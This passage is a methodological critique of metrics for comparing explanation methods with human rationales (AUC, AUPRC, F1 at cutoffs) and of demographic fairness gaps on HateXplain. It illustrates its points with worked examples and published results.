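The other two tasks are SST-2 and CoLA. CoLA is a collection of sentences that linguists judged acceptable or unacceptable, and the rationale for each unacceptable sentence is the part that makes it ungrammatical. For *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) collected new word-level rationales for both tasks, so the SST-2 rationales differ from the ones Ferreira and colleagues used, which came from phrase ratings.

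The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet annotated the training texts, and two people annotated the test texts. The two people's agreement was 0.84 on SST-2 and 0.64 on CoLA, but the CoLA figure comes from only 51 sentences. According to the paper's appendix, they checked rationales that the model had written, which would make it easier to agree than if they had written their own.

### ExpNet and the number of highlighted tokens

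ExpNet is a small neural network that learns to predict human rationales from the attention weights of a BERT classifier. For each token, it takes 24 weights from BERT's last layer and returns the probability that a person would mark the token. Mihaila trained it on two of three tasks and tested it on the third. He compared it with twelve attribution methods and a random baseline.

ExpNet has the highest F1 on all three tasks, but the methods highlight very different numbers of tokens. ExpNet highlights every token with a probability above 0.5. The other methods highlight a fixed number of top-scored tokens, which is meant to equal the average rationale length in the training data. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of highlighted tokens per rationale token:

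| | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 of ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| F1 of the best other method | 0.350 (GAE) | 0.356 (Grad-CAM) | 0.396 (Grad-CAM) |
| Fixed cutoff for the other methods | 3 | 15 | 9 |
| Highlighted per rationale token, ExpNet | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Highlighted per rationale token, best other method | 0.8 | 4.6 | 0.6 |

GAE combines attention with gradients, and Grad-CAM uses gradients at the last hidden layer.

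On CoLA, a cutoff of 15 tokens covers nearly all of most sentences, so the twelve methods have recalls of 0.88 to 1.00 and precisions of about 0.21. Rationales make up 21.6% of the tokens, so highlighting every token gives an F1 of 0.355, almost the same as Grad-CAM's 0.356. ExpNet would also have scored about 0.36 with this cutoff, because it would have highlighted nearly every token. The F1 scores on CoLA therefore don't show that ExpNet ranks tokens better than the other methods.

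The cutoff looks wrong for the test sentences. If people marked about a fifth of the tokens, an average rationale of 15 tokens would require sentences of about 70 tokens. Claude may have marked a much larger share of the tokens in the training sentences than people did in the test sentences.

On the other two tasks, the older methods highlight too few tokens. On HateXplain, 52% of the tokens that Grad-CAM highlights are in the rationale. If Grad-CAM highlighted as many tokens as ExpNet, it would match ExpNet's F1 as long as 39% of the additional tokens were correct. On SST-2, GAE's precision is 39%, and it would need only 23% of the additional tokens to be correct to match ExpNet's F1. The random baseline's precision on SST-2 was 26%, so adding random tokens might have closed most of the gap.

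The random baseline's reported F1 on CoLA is 0.387, higher than that of all twelve attribution methods. But its reported precision is 0.388, when random highlighting should have a precision close to the rationale share, about 0.21. The CoLA and HateXplain values may have been swapped, since 9 marked tokens out of 23.4 on HateXplain would be 38%. If so, random highlighting beats nine of the twelve methods on HateXplain, where it has the advantage of highlighting as many tokens as the annotators marked.

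These estimates are rough. With rationale shares of 26% on SST-2 and 38% on HateXplain, ExpNet's precision would be only slightly better than chance, which is hard to reconcile with its reported AUC, which is mostly above 0.7.

ExpNet has the highest AUC only on SST-2, while some gradient methods score slightly higher on CoLA and HateXplain. Mihaila pooled the tokens from all texts to calculate AUC, which should favour ExpNet because its probabilities have the same scale in every text. Mihaila concludes that ExpNet is better at selecting the right set of tokens, while some gradient methods are better at ranking them. The different cutoffs are a simpler explanation for most of the discrepancy.

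A fairer test would highlight the same number of tokens with every method. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* does this when it compares single-token explanations with those made of pairs of tokens or phrases, and it uses a random baseline of the same size.

*Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (Qureshi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of cutoff can substantially change a method's scores even when its attributions stay the same. The paper compares highlighting the top K words with highlighting all words above a threshold. On BullySent, a dataset of about 6,500 posts that mix Hindi and English, LIME's F1 was 0.45 with the top K words and 0.34 with a threshold. Its intersection over union (the number of words in both the highlights and the rationale, divided by the number in either) fell from 0.27 to 0.11,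 which moved LIME from first place to third. On HateXplain, the threshold instead raised the F1 of integrated gradients from 0.39 to 0.44.

### LIME-LLM's lead on AUC and AUPRC

LIME deletes words at random, which often leaves a broken sentence. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) replaces the words instead. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes 20 variants of each text, keeping some words fixed and filling in the others. Half of the variants are meant to keep the predicted label and half to change it. A linear model then produces the scores, as in LIME.

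The method was tested on 50 texts from each task, with AUC as the primary metric and AUPRC also reported for the same attributions. LLiMe is an earlier method in which a language model paraphrases the text freely.

| Method | SST-2 AUC | SST-2 AUPRC | HateXplain AUC | HateXplain AUPRC | CoLA AUC | CoLA AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.425 | 0.627 | 0.485 | 0.598 | 0.457 |
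| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.483 | 0.579 | 0.491 | 0.540 | 0.402 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.455 | 0.521 | 0.415 | 0.544 | 0.393 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.299 | 0.480 | 0.312 | 0.391 | 0.261 |
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.366 | 0.336 | 0.234 | 0.255 | 0.210 |

LIME-LLM has the highest AUC on all three tasks but the highest AUPRC only on CoLA. Integrated gradients, which needs access to the model's internals, has the highest AUPRC on SST-2 and HateXplain. LIME-LLM is a close second on HateXplain and third on SST-2, behind SHAP, which does not need that access.

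Mihaila and colleagues attribute the difference to a "Manifold Trade-off" between realistic text and precision. In their view, gradient methods pick out single words, as annotators do, while LIME-LLM changes whole phrases to keep the text fluent, which spreads importance over neighbouring words.

This could explain the result on SST-2, but it doesn't fit the whole table. LIME-LLM has the highest AUPRC on CoLA. The paper describes LIME as isolating single words with high precision, yet LIME has the lowest AUPRC on both CoLA and HateXplain. Also, spreading importance over a phrase lowers AUPRC only when unmarked words in the phrase outrank marked ones. Someone reading the highlights then sees more irrelevant words, so the lower AUPRC on SST-2 is a real disadvantage for that use.

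Some of these gaps are too small to trust. If the difference in AUC between two methods has a standard deviation of 0.2 across texts, its mean over 50 texts has a standard error of about 0.03. LIME-LLM's lead over integrated gradients on SST-2 is only 0.016, and its deficit in AUPRC on HateXplain is 0.006. The published confidence intervals include only the randomness within LIME, not the variation from the choice of texts.

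LIME-LLM's lead on AUC also depends on which language model writes the variants. With GPT-4.1 instead of Claude, its AUC was 0.578 on SST-2 and 0.550 on HateXplain, both below integrated gradients. With Gemini 3 Flash, LIME-LLM still led on those two tasks but tied with SHAP on CoLA, at 0.544.

### A 135% gain over a score below chance

The paper reports that LIME-LLM outperforms LIME by 34% to 135% in AUC. The largest gain is on CoLA, where AUC rises from 0.255 to 0.598. Random scores would have an AUC of about 0.5, which is already 96% higher than LIME's, so 0.245 of the 0.343 increase only brings the score up to chance.

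| Task | LIME | LIME-LLM | Relative gain | Gain of random scores over LIME | LIME with its ranking reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.510 | 0.681 | 34% | −2% | 0.490 |
| HateXplain | 0.336 | 0.627 | 87% | 49% | 0.664 |
| CoLA | 0.255 | 0.598 | 135% | 96% | 0.745 |

A percentage gain measures AUC from zero, which is the score of a perfectly inverted ranking. This is why the percentage is largest on CoLA, where LIME-LLM has its lowest AUC. Giving both scores next to the chance level of 0.5 would be clearer.

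Mihaila and colleagues suggest that LIME scores low because deleting words from an ungrammatical sentence gives it no useful signal. But without a signal, its AUC should be about 0.5, not 0.255. SHAP also deletes words, and its AUC on CoLA is 0.544. Chance is also an unlikely cause. If a CoLA sentence has ten tokens, two of them marked, the mean AUC of random rankings over 50 sentences has a standard error of about 0.03. Ties can't be responsible either, because they pull AUC towards 0.5.

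A reversed sign would explain all three of LIME's results. LIME scores words for one class at a time, and the official software defaults to class 1, which in CoLA is "acceptable". The study used the default parameters but tested only unacceptable sentences, so the words that make a sentence unacceptable would have had negative scores and ranked last.

The SST-2 sample was balanced between positive and negative reviews. Scoring tokens for the same class in every review would reverse about half of the rankings and give an average AUC near 0.5, which matches the reported 0.510. The HateXplain sample contained no normal posts, so scoring tokens for the class "normal" would also reverse the rankings there.

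Mathew and colleagues, who created HateXplain, report an AUPRC of 0.747 for LIME with a BERT classifier on that dataset, compared with 0.234 in the LIME-LLM study. The gap also suggests that something went wrong. The two studies used different samples and may have calculated the area differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

If the sign was reversed, LIME's correct AUC would be 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, and LIME would beat LIME-LLM on both datasets. The researchers could check this by recalculating LIME's scores for the predicted class.

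Tied scores may matter for LLiMe, which failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the HateXplain posts, probably because the language model refused to paraphrase toxic text. If every token in a failed post received the same score, that post would have an AUC of 0.5, and LLiMe's average of 0.480 would mostly reflect the failures. If the researchers left the failed posts out, the average comes from only about seven posts.

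### AUPRC alongside F1 at the length of the rationale

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* proposes the rationalized transformer predictor (RTP), a classifier that scores its input tokens while it classifies the text. The paper avoids unequal cutoffs by reporting AUPRC and an F1 that is the same as R@K.

The two test sets are film reviews and INAS, a set of abstracts from invasion biology labelled with the hypotheses they address. These are some of the results:

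| Method | Reviews, AUPRC | Reviews, R@K | INAS, AUPRC | INAS, R@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTP | 0.567 | 0.544 | 0.445 | 0.416 |
| L2E-MaRC | 0.565 | 0.534 | 0.431 | 0.402 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.376 | 0.371 | 0.315 | 0.318 |
| CAR | 0.384 | 0.376 | 0.314 | 0.280 |
| Random | 0.316 | 0.312 | 0.220 | 0.222 |

L2E-MaRC is a network trained to imitate another method's explanations, and CAR is a classifier that selects separate evidence for each class. RTP leads on both metrics on both datasets, though only narrowly over L2E-MaRC. Every method highlights the same number of tokens, so RTP's lead in R@K can't come from a favourable cutoff, as ExpNet's could.

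R@K is also easier to interpret than the paper's F1 averaged over 19 cutoffs, from 5% to 95% of the tokens. A perfect ranking cannot average 1, because most of those cutoffs select too many or too few tokens. If annotators marked 22% of a text, a perfect ranking would average 0.60. RTP's average F1 of 0.362 on INAS is therefore closer to the best possible score than it would be if the maximum were 1.

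AUPRC adds information about the rest of the ranking. On INAS, integrated gradients and CAR have almost the same AUPRC, but integrated gradients has a clearly higher R@K. CAR must do better at other cutoffs, perhaps among the first few words. It could also benefit from ties if the software used the trapezoid rule. If a tool highlights about as many words as people mark, integrated gradients is the better choice, but AUPRC alone wouldn't show this.

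### How often the metrics disagree

The next table counts the pairs of methods, or of model-method combinations, that two metrics rank in opposite order. It leaves out random and supervised baselines and ties in the published scores.

| Study | Metrics | Pairs | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mihaila and colleagues | AUC and AUPRC | 30 | 4 |
| *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* | AUPRC and R@K | 131 | 5 |
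| Mathew and colleagues | AUPRC and F1 of the top five tokens | 45 | 4 |
| Qureshi and colleagues | F1 with top K and with a threshold | 12 | 0 |
| Qureshi and colleagues | intersection over union with top K and with a threshold | 10 | 2 |

Reversals are about as rare as in the Eval4NLP competition, but they can still affect a paper's main claim. Three of the four reversals in the LIME-LLM study involve LIME-LLM itself. All four in the HateXplain study involve the attention of a BERT model trained on the human rationales. That attention ranks fifth of ten by F1 and ninth by AUPRC.

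Studies of larger language models, or of long documents, often emphasise one measure of agreement, so readers can't check whether another measure would reverse the ranking of methods. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used AUPRC to test a method called MACS on Llama 3.1-8B. The model answered 350 questions about short passages, and the words of the correct answer in the passage served as the rationale. MACS scored 0.601 ± 0.03, and AttnLRP, a gradient method, scored 0.565 ± 0.03.

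The model produces a new set of attributions for each word it generates, and Lan and colleagues kept the highest AUPRC for each question. Taking the maximum raises the chance level. Random scores should have an AP of about 0.05 on a passage of average length (169 tokens) with a four-token answer, but the random baseline got 0.113. Taking the maximum also favours methods whose scores vary a lot from one generated word to the next.

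*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) used AUC to compare explanations of a model that predicts the outcomes of court appeals. Annotators had marked the important segments of each judgment, and longer segments counted for more in the AUC. The new method scored 0.77, SHAP 0.74, integrated gradients 0.65, LIME 0.62 and random scores 0.47. Because court judgments are long, a method could have a high AUC even with irrelevant segments at the top of its ranking, as ranking A of the long review does. Reporting AP as well would show whether this happens.

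Other measures depend on the size of the scores as well as their order. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) measures how much of the total attribution falls on annotated evidence. *Learning Evidence Highlighting for Frozen LLMs* (2026) reports an F1 of up to 0.78 for tokens that score above 0.5. Like ExpNet's F1, this result depends on the threshold.

Whichever metric researchers use, random scores may be too weak a baseline. Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak (2026), in *Reading Why*, compared attributions with the words that people highlighted in e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Their model's attributions matched the highlights better than integrated gradients did for an ordinary Transformer. But ranking the words by their position in the text, which requires no model, matched the highlights better than either method.

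## Comparing demographic groups and annotation schemes

Moderators who review hate speech may rely on the words a tool highlights, so it matters whether the highlights are equally good for posts about different groups. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) measured this in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, using HateXplain, whose annotators also recorded which groups each post targets. Their main metric is AUPRC, which they chose "due to the strong token-level class imbalance induced by sparse rationales". But if annotators marked a smaller share of tokens in posts about one group, AUPRC will differ between groups even when the attributions rank tokens equally well.

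### The largest gap between groups

Talukdar and colleagues calculated AUPRC for each post, averaged it over the posts about each of eight groups, and subtracted the lowest group mean from the highest. They call this difference the explanation fairness gap.

They compared three classifiers: BERT, RoBERTa (a version of BERT with more training) and ADV-RoBERTa, which adds two training losses to RoBERTa. One loss teaches the model to predict which tokens people marked. The other is adversarial: a small second network tries to guess the targeted group from the classifier's internal representation, and the classifier learns to make that guess fail. The mean AUPRC for each group was:

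| Targeted group | BERT, integrated gradients | RoBERTa, integrated gradients | ADV-RoBERTa, integrated gradients | BERT, SHAP | RoBERTa, SHAP | ADV-RoBERTa, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Arabs | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Gay people | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Caucasians | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
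| Muslims | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Jews | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Africans | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Refugees | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Highest minus lowest | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Gap as reported | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The reported gaps don't quite match the differences between the group scores. The largest discrepancy is for BERT with integrated gradients, where the reported gap is 0.08 but the scores, 0.58 and 0.47, differ by 0.11. Whether we use the reported gaps or the score differences, the gap is widest for BERT and narrowest for ADV-RoBERTa.

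A second experiment separates the two losses, using integrated gradients:

| Training | Mean AUPRC | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa alone | 0.55 | 0.058 |
| with the rationale loss | 0.58 | 0.052 |
| with the adversarial loss | 0.56 | 0.036 |
| with both | 0.59 | 0.030 |

The rationale loss mostly raises AUPRC, and the adversarial loss mostly narrows the gap. Increasing the adversarial loss weight from 0.1 to 1.0 narrowed the gap further, from 0.048 to 0.024. Each result comes from a single random seed.

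The SHAP gaps could be noise. Talukdar and colleagues calculated SHAP for only 1,400 rows, or 175 per group if they split them evenly. The effect sizes in the paper imply that AUPRC has a standard deviation of about 0.3 across rows, so each group mean would have a standard error of about 0.023. The highest and lowest of eight such means would differ by about 0.06 on average even if the groups were identical. BERT's reported SHAP gap is 0.07, and the paper's test for differences between groups gives p = 0.10.

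The gap for BERT with integrated gradients is much too large to be noise. It is based on nearly 27,000 rows, but many are repeats because each post has a separate row for each combination of annotator and targeted group. Even if only a third of the rows are independent, the difference between women and refugees is about six standard errors.

### Equal rankings with unequal AP

A gap that isn't noise may still come from the annotations instead of the attributions. In this constructed example, three posts stand for three groups:

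| Post | Tokens | Marked | Rationale share | Ranks of the marked tokens | AUC | AP | R@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 4 | 17% | 1, 3, 8, 18 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 24 | 6 | 25% | 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, 20 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | 17% | 1, 7 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

In post 1, the marked tokens have 0, 1, 5 and 14 unmarked tokens ranked above them, so 20 of the 80 pairs are misordered and AUC is 0.75. In post 2, 27 of 108 pairs are misordered, and in post 3, 5 of 20 are, so AUC is also 0.75 for both.

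AP is 0.09 higher for post 2 than for post 1 because a larger share of its tokens is marked. Post 3 has the same share of marked tokens as post 1, but its AP is 0.07 higher because the text is half as long. Length has the same effect on random rankings. When 17% of tokens are marked, chance AP is 0.27 for a text of 24 tokens and 0.33 for one of 12. R@K is equal across these posts, but it usually rises with the share of marked tokens too.

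Under Talukdar and colleagues' definition, posts 1 and 2 have a fairness gap of 0.09. Closing this gap could make the explanations less fair. If the marked tokens of post 2 moved down to ranks 1, 3, 5, 9, 14 and 20, its AP would be 0.56, almost the same as post 1's, but its AUC would fall to 0.71. The group with more marked tokens would then have the worse ranking.

Studies of other kinds of data have raised the same concern. *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers* (2023) warns that differences in AP between groups depend heavily on how common positives are in each group, whereas differences in true and false positive rates don't. *meval* (2025), which describes a toolbox for evaluating medical models on patient subgroups, argues that precision-recall curves aren't meaningfully comparable when the samples have different shares of positives.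 McDermott and colleagues' third theorem concerns a separate problem, involving a single ranking of items from several groups.

### Could the annotations explain the published gap?

Talukdar and colleagues give only an overall rationale share, 19.4%. They don't break down rationale share or post length by targeted group, and they don't adjust for either.

The published descriptions of HateXplain don't give the share of tokens highlighted for each target group. Mathew and colleagues report the average number of highlighted tokens only by label, 5.47 for hateful posts and 5.48 for offensive ones. Offensive posts most often target women, while hateful posts most often target Africans, Muslims and Jews. Because the two averages are nearly equal, these differences in labels are less likely to explain any difference in rationale length between groups. The words used against each group could still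 matter, since a single slur makes a short rationale while a stereotype may take a whole clause. The dataset is public, so anyone could calculate the shares.

In the constructed example, increasing the share by eight percentage points raised AP by 0.09. At that rate, a difference in the share of about ten points between posts about women and posts about refugees would account for BERT's gap of 0.11, and a difference of about three points would account for ADV-RoBERTa's gap of 0.03. Smaller differences would be enough if posts about women are shorter.

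The group scores give mixed evidence on whether the annotations explain the differences between groups. Women and Arabs have the two highest scores for all three models and both attribution methods. A higher share of marked tokens or shorter posts would produce this pattern, since the human rationales are the same for every model and method. But refugees have BERT's lowest score with integrated gradients and its third highest with SHAP. The annotations alone can't explain that change, though noise in the small SHAP sample could.

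The finding that the adversarial loss narrowed the gap is more convincing than the gap itself. The posts and marks were the same for all four versions of RoBERTa, so a change in the share of marked tokens can't explain the narrowing. The loss also raised mean AUPRC by only 0.01, too little to have narrowed the gap just by bringing every group closer to the maximum. It seems to have changed the groups' attributions by different amounts, but without each group's share we can't tell whether their rankings became more or less equal.

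The paper's second metric has the same weakness. It highlights every token that scores at or above the post's median, which is about half of them, and calculates intersection over union with the rationale. The highest possible score is therefore 0.25/0.50 = 0.50 when the rationale covers a quarter of the tokens, and 0.33 when it covers 17%.

### Annotation rules also change the share

Annotation schemes can differ as much as demographic groups do. For the same Eval4NLP sentences, Fomicheva and colleagues compared highlighted errors with labels from post-editing, which mark every word a translator changed. Correcting one error often means changing several related words, so the post-editing labels cover more words.

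| Words | Highlighted as errors | Labelled by post-editing |
|---|---|---|
| Estonian–English, translation | 18% | 26% |
| Romanian–English, translation | 13% | 22% |
| Estonian–English, source | 14% | 22% |
| Romanian–English, source | 9% | 20% |

For a 20-word translation, switching from highlighting to post-editing would raise chance AP from 0.29 to 0.36 at the Estonian shares and from 0.25 to 0.33 at the Romanian shares. These increases are about as large as the gaps between groups that Talukdar and colleagues report for BERT.

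The share of marked tokens also depends on how researchers combine several annotators' marks. In HateXplain, one annotator's marks cover about 23% of a post. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) kept only the tokens a majority had marked, which left 3.4 of 23.9 tokens per post on average, or 14%. *Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT* (2022) tried three other rules for training: the tokens all annotators marked, the tokens any annotator marked (the union), and the average of the marks.

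The Romanian sentence from the first section shows how these rules affect the metrics. The method's top five of the eleven tokens were, in order, "Austria" (marked by two annotators), "withdrawal" (all three), "20" (one), "August" (one) and "in" (two).

| Tokens in the rationale | Marked | AUC | AP | R@K | Chance AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| marked by all three annotators | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
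| marked by at least two | 3 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| marked by anyone | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

The attributions are identical in every row, yet AP doubles and R@K covers its full range. AUC changes much less.

A union can also lower the scores. If the method had ranked "Austria", "withdrawal" and "in" first and put "20" and "August" last, all three metrics would be 1 with the majority vote. With the union, AUC would fall to 0.60, AP to 0.77 and R@K to 0.60. AUC falls as far as R@K because two of the five marked tokens rank below every unmarked one.

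The effective rule can vary within a dataset. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* keeps a token if at least half of the annotators who supplied rationales marked it. HateXplain posts have rationales from two or three people. With three, this is a majority vote, but with two, one mark is enough, which gives the union of the two rationales. If posts about one group more often have only two rationales, perhaps because annotators disagreed about whether the posts were offensive, those posts will tend to have larger combined rationales and a higher AP.

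### Scoring against graded rationales

When researchers average the marks in the Romanian sentence, "withdrawal" gets a label of 1, "Austria" and "in" get 0.67, "20" and "August" get 0.33, and the other six tokens get 0.

AUC extends to such labels as the fraction of token pairs with different labels that are ranked correctly. The sentence has 38 such pairs and the example ranking misorders three of them, so the score is 0.92.

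AUPRC is harder to extend, because precision and recall count tokens as either marked or unmarked. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato and colleagues treat the graded rationale as "a continuous relevance signal" and the model's attention as the predicted scores, but they give no formula. Elsewhere they describe AUPRC in the usual way, for tokens that are either marked or not. Scikit-learn's average precision function rejects labels like 0.67, so some further step is necessary. There are at least three possibilities:

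- A threshold turns the grades back into ones and zeros. The example ranking then scores 0.50, 0.87 or 1.00, as in the table above.
- Averaging AP over the three possible thresholds gives 0.79. A ranking in order of the grades would score 1.
- Adding up grades instead of counting tokens makes precision the average grade of the selected tokens, and recall the fraction of the total grade that they contain. The example ranking scores 0.70, but even a perfect ranking scores only 0.83, because most of the marked tokens have grades below 1.

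With the third version, the highest possible score depends on how much the annotators disagree. A group whose posts are more ambiguous would have a lower AUPRC even if the attributions were perfect.

Muscato and colleagues trained two kinds of model on HateXplain and on HateBRXplain, the Portuguese dataset of comments on politicians. SRA learns to match its attention to the rationale while it learns to classify. MRP first learns to predict hidden parts of the rationale and then learns to classify. They trained each kind on majority-vote, union and graded rationales, among others. For graded rationales, the table shows the version with the highest AUPRC:

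| Dataset and model | Majority vote | Union | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain, SRA | 0.753 | 0.764 | 0.798 |
| HateXplain, MRP | 0.745 | 0.239 | 0.435 |
| HateBRXplain, SRA | 0.831 | 0.763 | 0.814 |
| HateBRXplain, MRP | 0.607 | 0.502 | 0.578 |

They conclude that evaluation generally favours softer rationales (union and graded ones). AUPRC supports this for only one of the four combinations. In the other three, training on the majority vote gives the highest AUPRC, by a wide margin for MRP on HateXplain.

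The result for that model is the opposite with token F1, which is 0.504 with the majority vote, 0.534 with the union and 0.552 with graded rationales. Across the configurations, the correlation between token F1 and AUPRC is 0.50 on HateXplain and 0.65 on HateBRXplain. Intersection over union and AUPRC are almost uncorrelated on HateXplain, at 0.01.

An SRA model trained on randomly chosen tokens instead of human-marked ones still had an AUPRC of 0.681 on HateXplain. Much of the agreement with annotators may therefore come from learning to classify, which would make the benefit of human marks smaller than it appears from the scores.

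The Portuguese data has two annotators per comment, so a token's grade can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. The study's threshold of 0.5 keeps every token that either annotator marked if a tie counts as a mark, and only the tokens that both marked if it doesn't. The comparison with graded rationales therefore depends on how the majority vote treats ties.

### Remedies

The three constructed posts have the same AUC, so a score that compares groups fairly should be nearly equal for all three. The next table shows the results of applying several proposed remedies.

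| Score | Post 1 (24 tokens, 17% marked) | Post 2 (24 tokens, 25% marked) | Post 3 (12 tokens, 17% marked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| AP | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| AP divided by rationale share | 3.4 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Chance-corrected AP | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| AP recalculated for a 17% share | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Area under the precision-recall-gain curve | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

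The simplest remedy is to report AUC alongside AP. Mathew and colleagues already use AUC to compare groups, but for the classifier's predictions rather than its explanations. If two groups differ in AP but not in AUC, the cause could be the share of tokens marked, the length of the text or a real difference near the top of the ranking. AUC can't separate these causes, so it is a useful check on AP but doesn't replace it for a tool that highlights a few words.

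Dividing AP by the share overcorrects, making post 2 look worse than post 1 and the short post look best. The results in *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* show the same bias towards rare outcomes. Kidney disease has a higher AUC (0.74) than myelodysplastic syndromes (0.71), a rarer group of blood disorders, but a lower ratio of AP to share (2.5 against 6.1). Chance-corrected AP is better, but it still rises with the share, as the translation data showed.

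Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, rescale both axes of the precision-recall plot. With p as the share of positives, they define

precision gain = (precision − p) / [(1 − p) × precision],

recall gain = (recall − p) / [(1 − p) × recall].

Precision gain is 0 when precision equals p and 1 when precision is perfect, and recall gain is defined the same way. Selecting every token gives a precision gain of 0 and a recall gain of 1 for any p, so the baseline does not change with p. Straight lines between points are also valid on this plot, and the area under the curve is related to the expected F1 score. These are advantages when choosing between models on the same data.

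Precision-recall-gain curves don't make groups comparable when they differ in p, the share of tokens marked as rationale. Precision gain equals 1 − FPR/recall, which doesn't depend on p, but recall gain does. A recall of 0.5 corresponds to a recall gain of 0.80 in post 1 and 0.67 in post 2. Post 1's lower share gives more of the plot's width to the start of the ranking, where precision gain is usually highest, so post 1 has a larger area under the curve than post 2, even though its AP is lower.

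The effect is stronger when very few tokens are marked, and *Master your Metrics with Calibration* says the area is hardly usable when the imbalance is extreme. In the long review with 16 marked tokens out of 800, finding the first one raises recall gain from below zero to 0.69, so more than two thirds of the plot's width depends on that token's rank.

Recalculating precision for a common share works well for posts 1 and 2, whose scores become 0.57 and 0.58. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) recommends doing this and always reporting the class ratio of the test data. But recalculation doesn't remove the effect of length, so post 3 still has the highest AP.

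Matched subsets control for both post length and the number of marked tokens. Researchers could sort posts into cells by these two values, calculate each group's mean AP within each cell, and average the cells with the same weights for every group. This seems feasible with integrated gradients, since even the smallest group in HateXplain has over 1,200 rows, but not with SHAP, where each group has 175. If people express hatred of one group in longer phrases than hatred of another, the matched posts will be less typical of each group.

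Talukdar and colleagues could usefully start by publishing each group's average post length, rationale share and AUPRC for random scores. If the AUPRC for random scores were also highest for women and Arabs, part of the gap would come from the annotations, and comparing matched posts could show how much of the gap remains.
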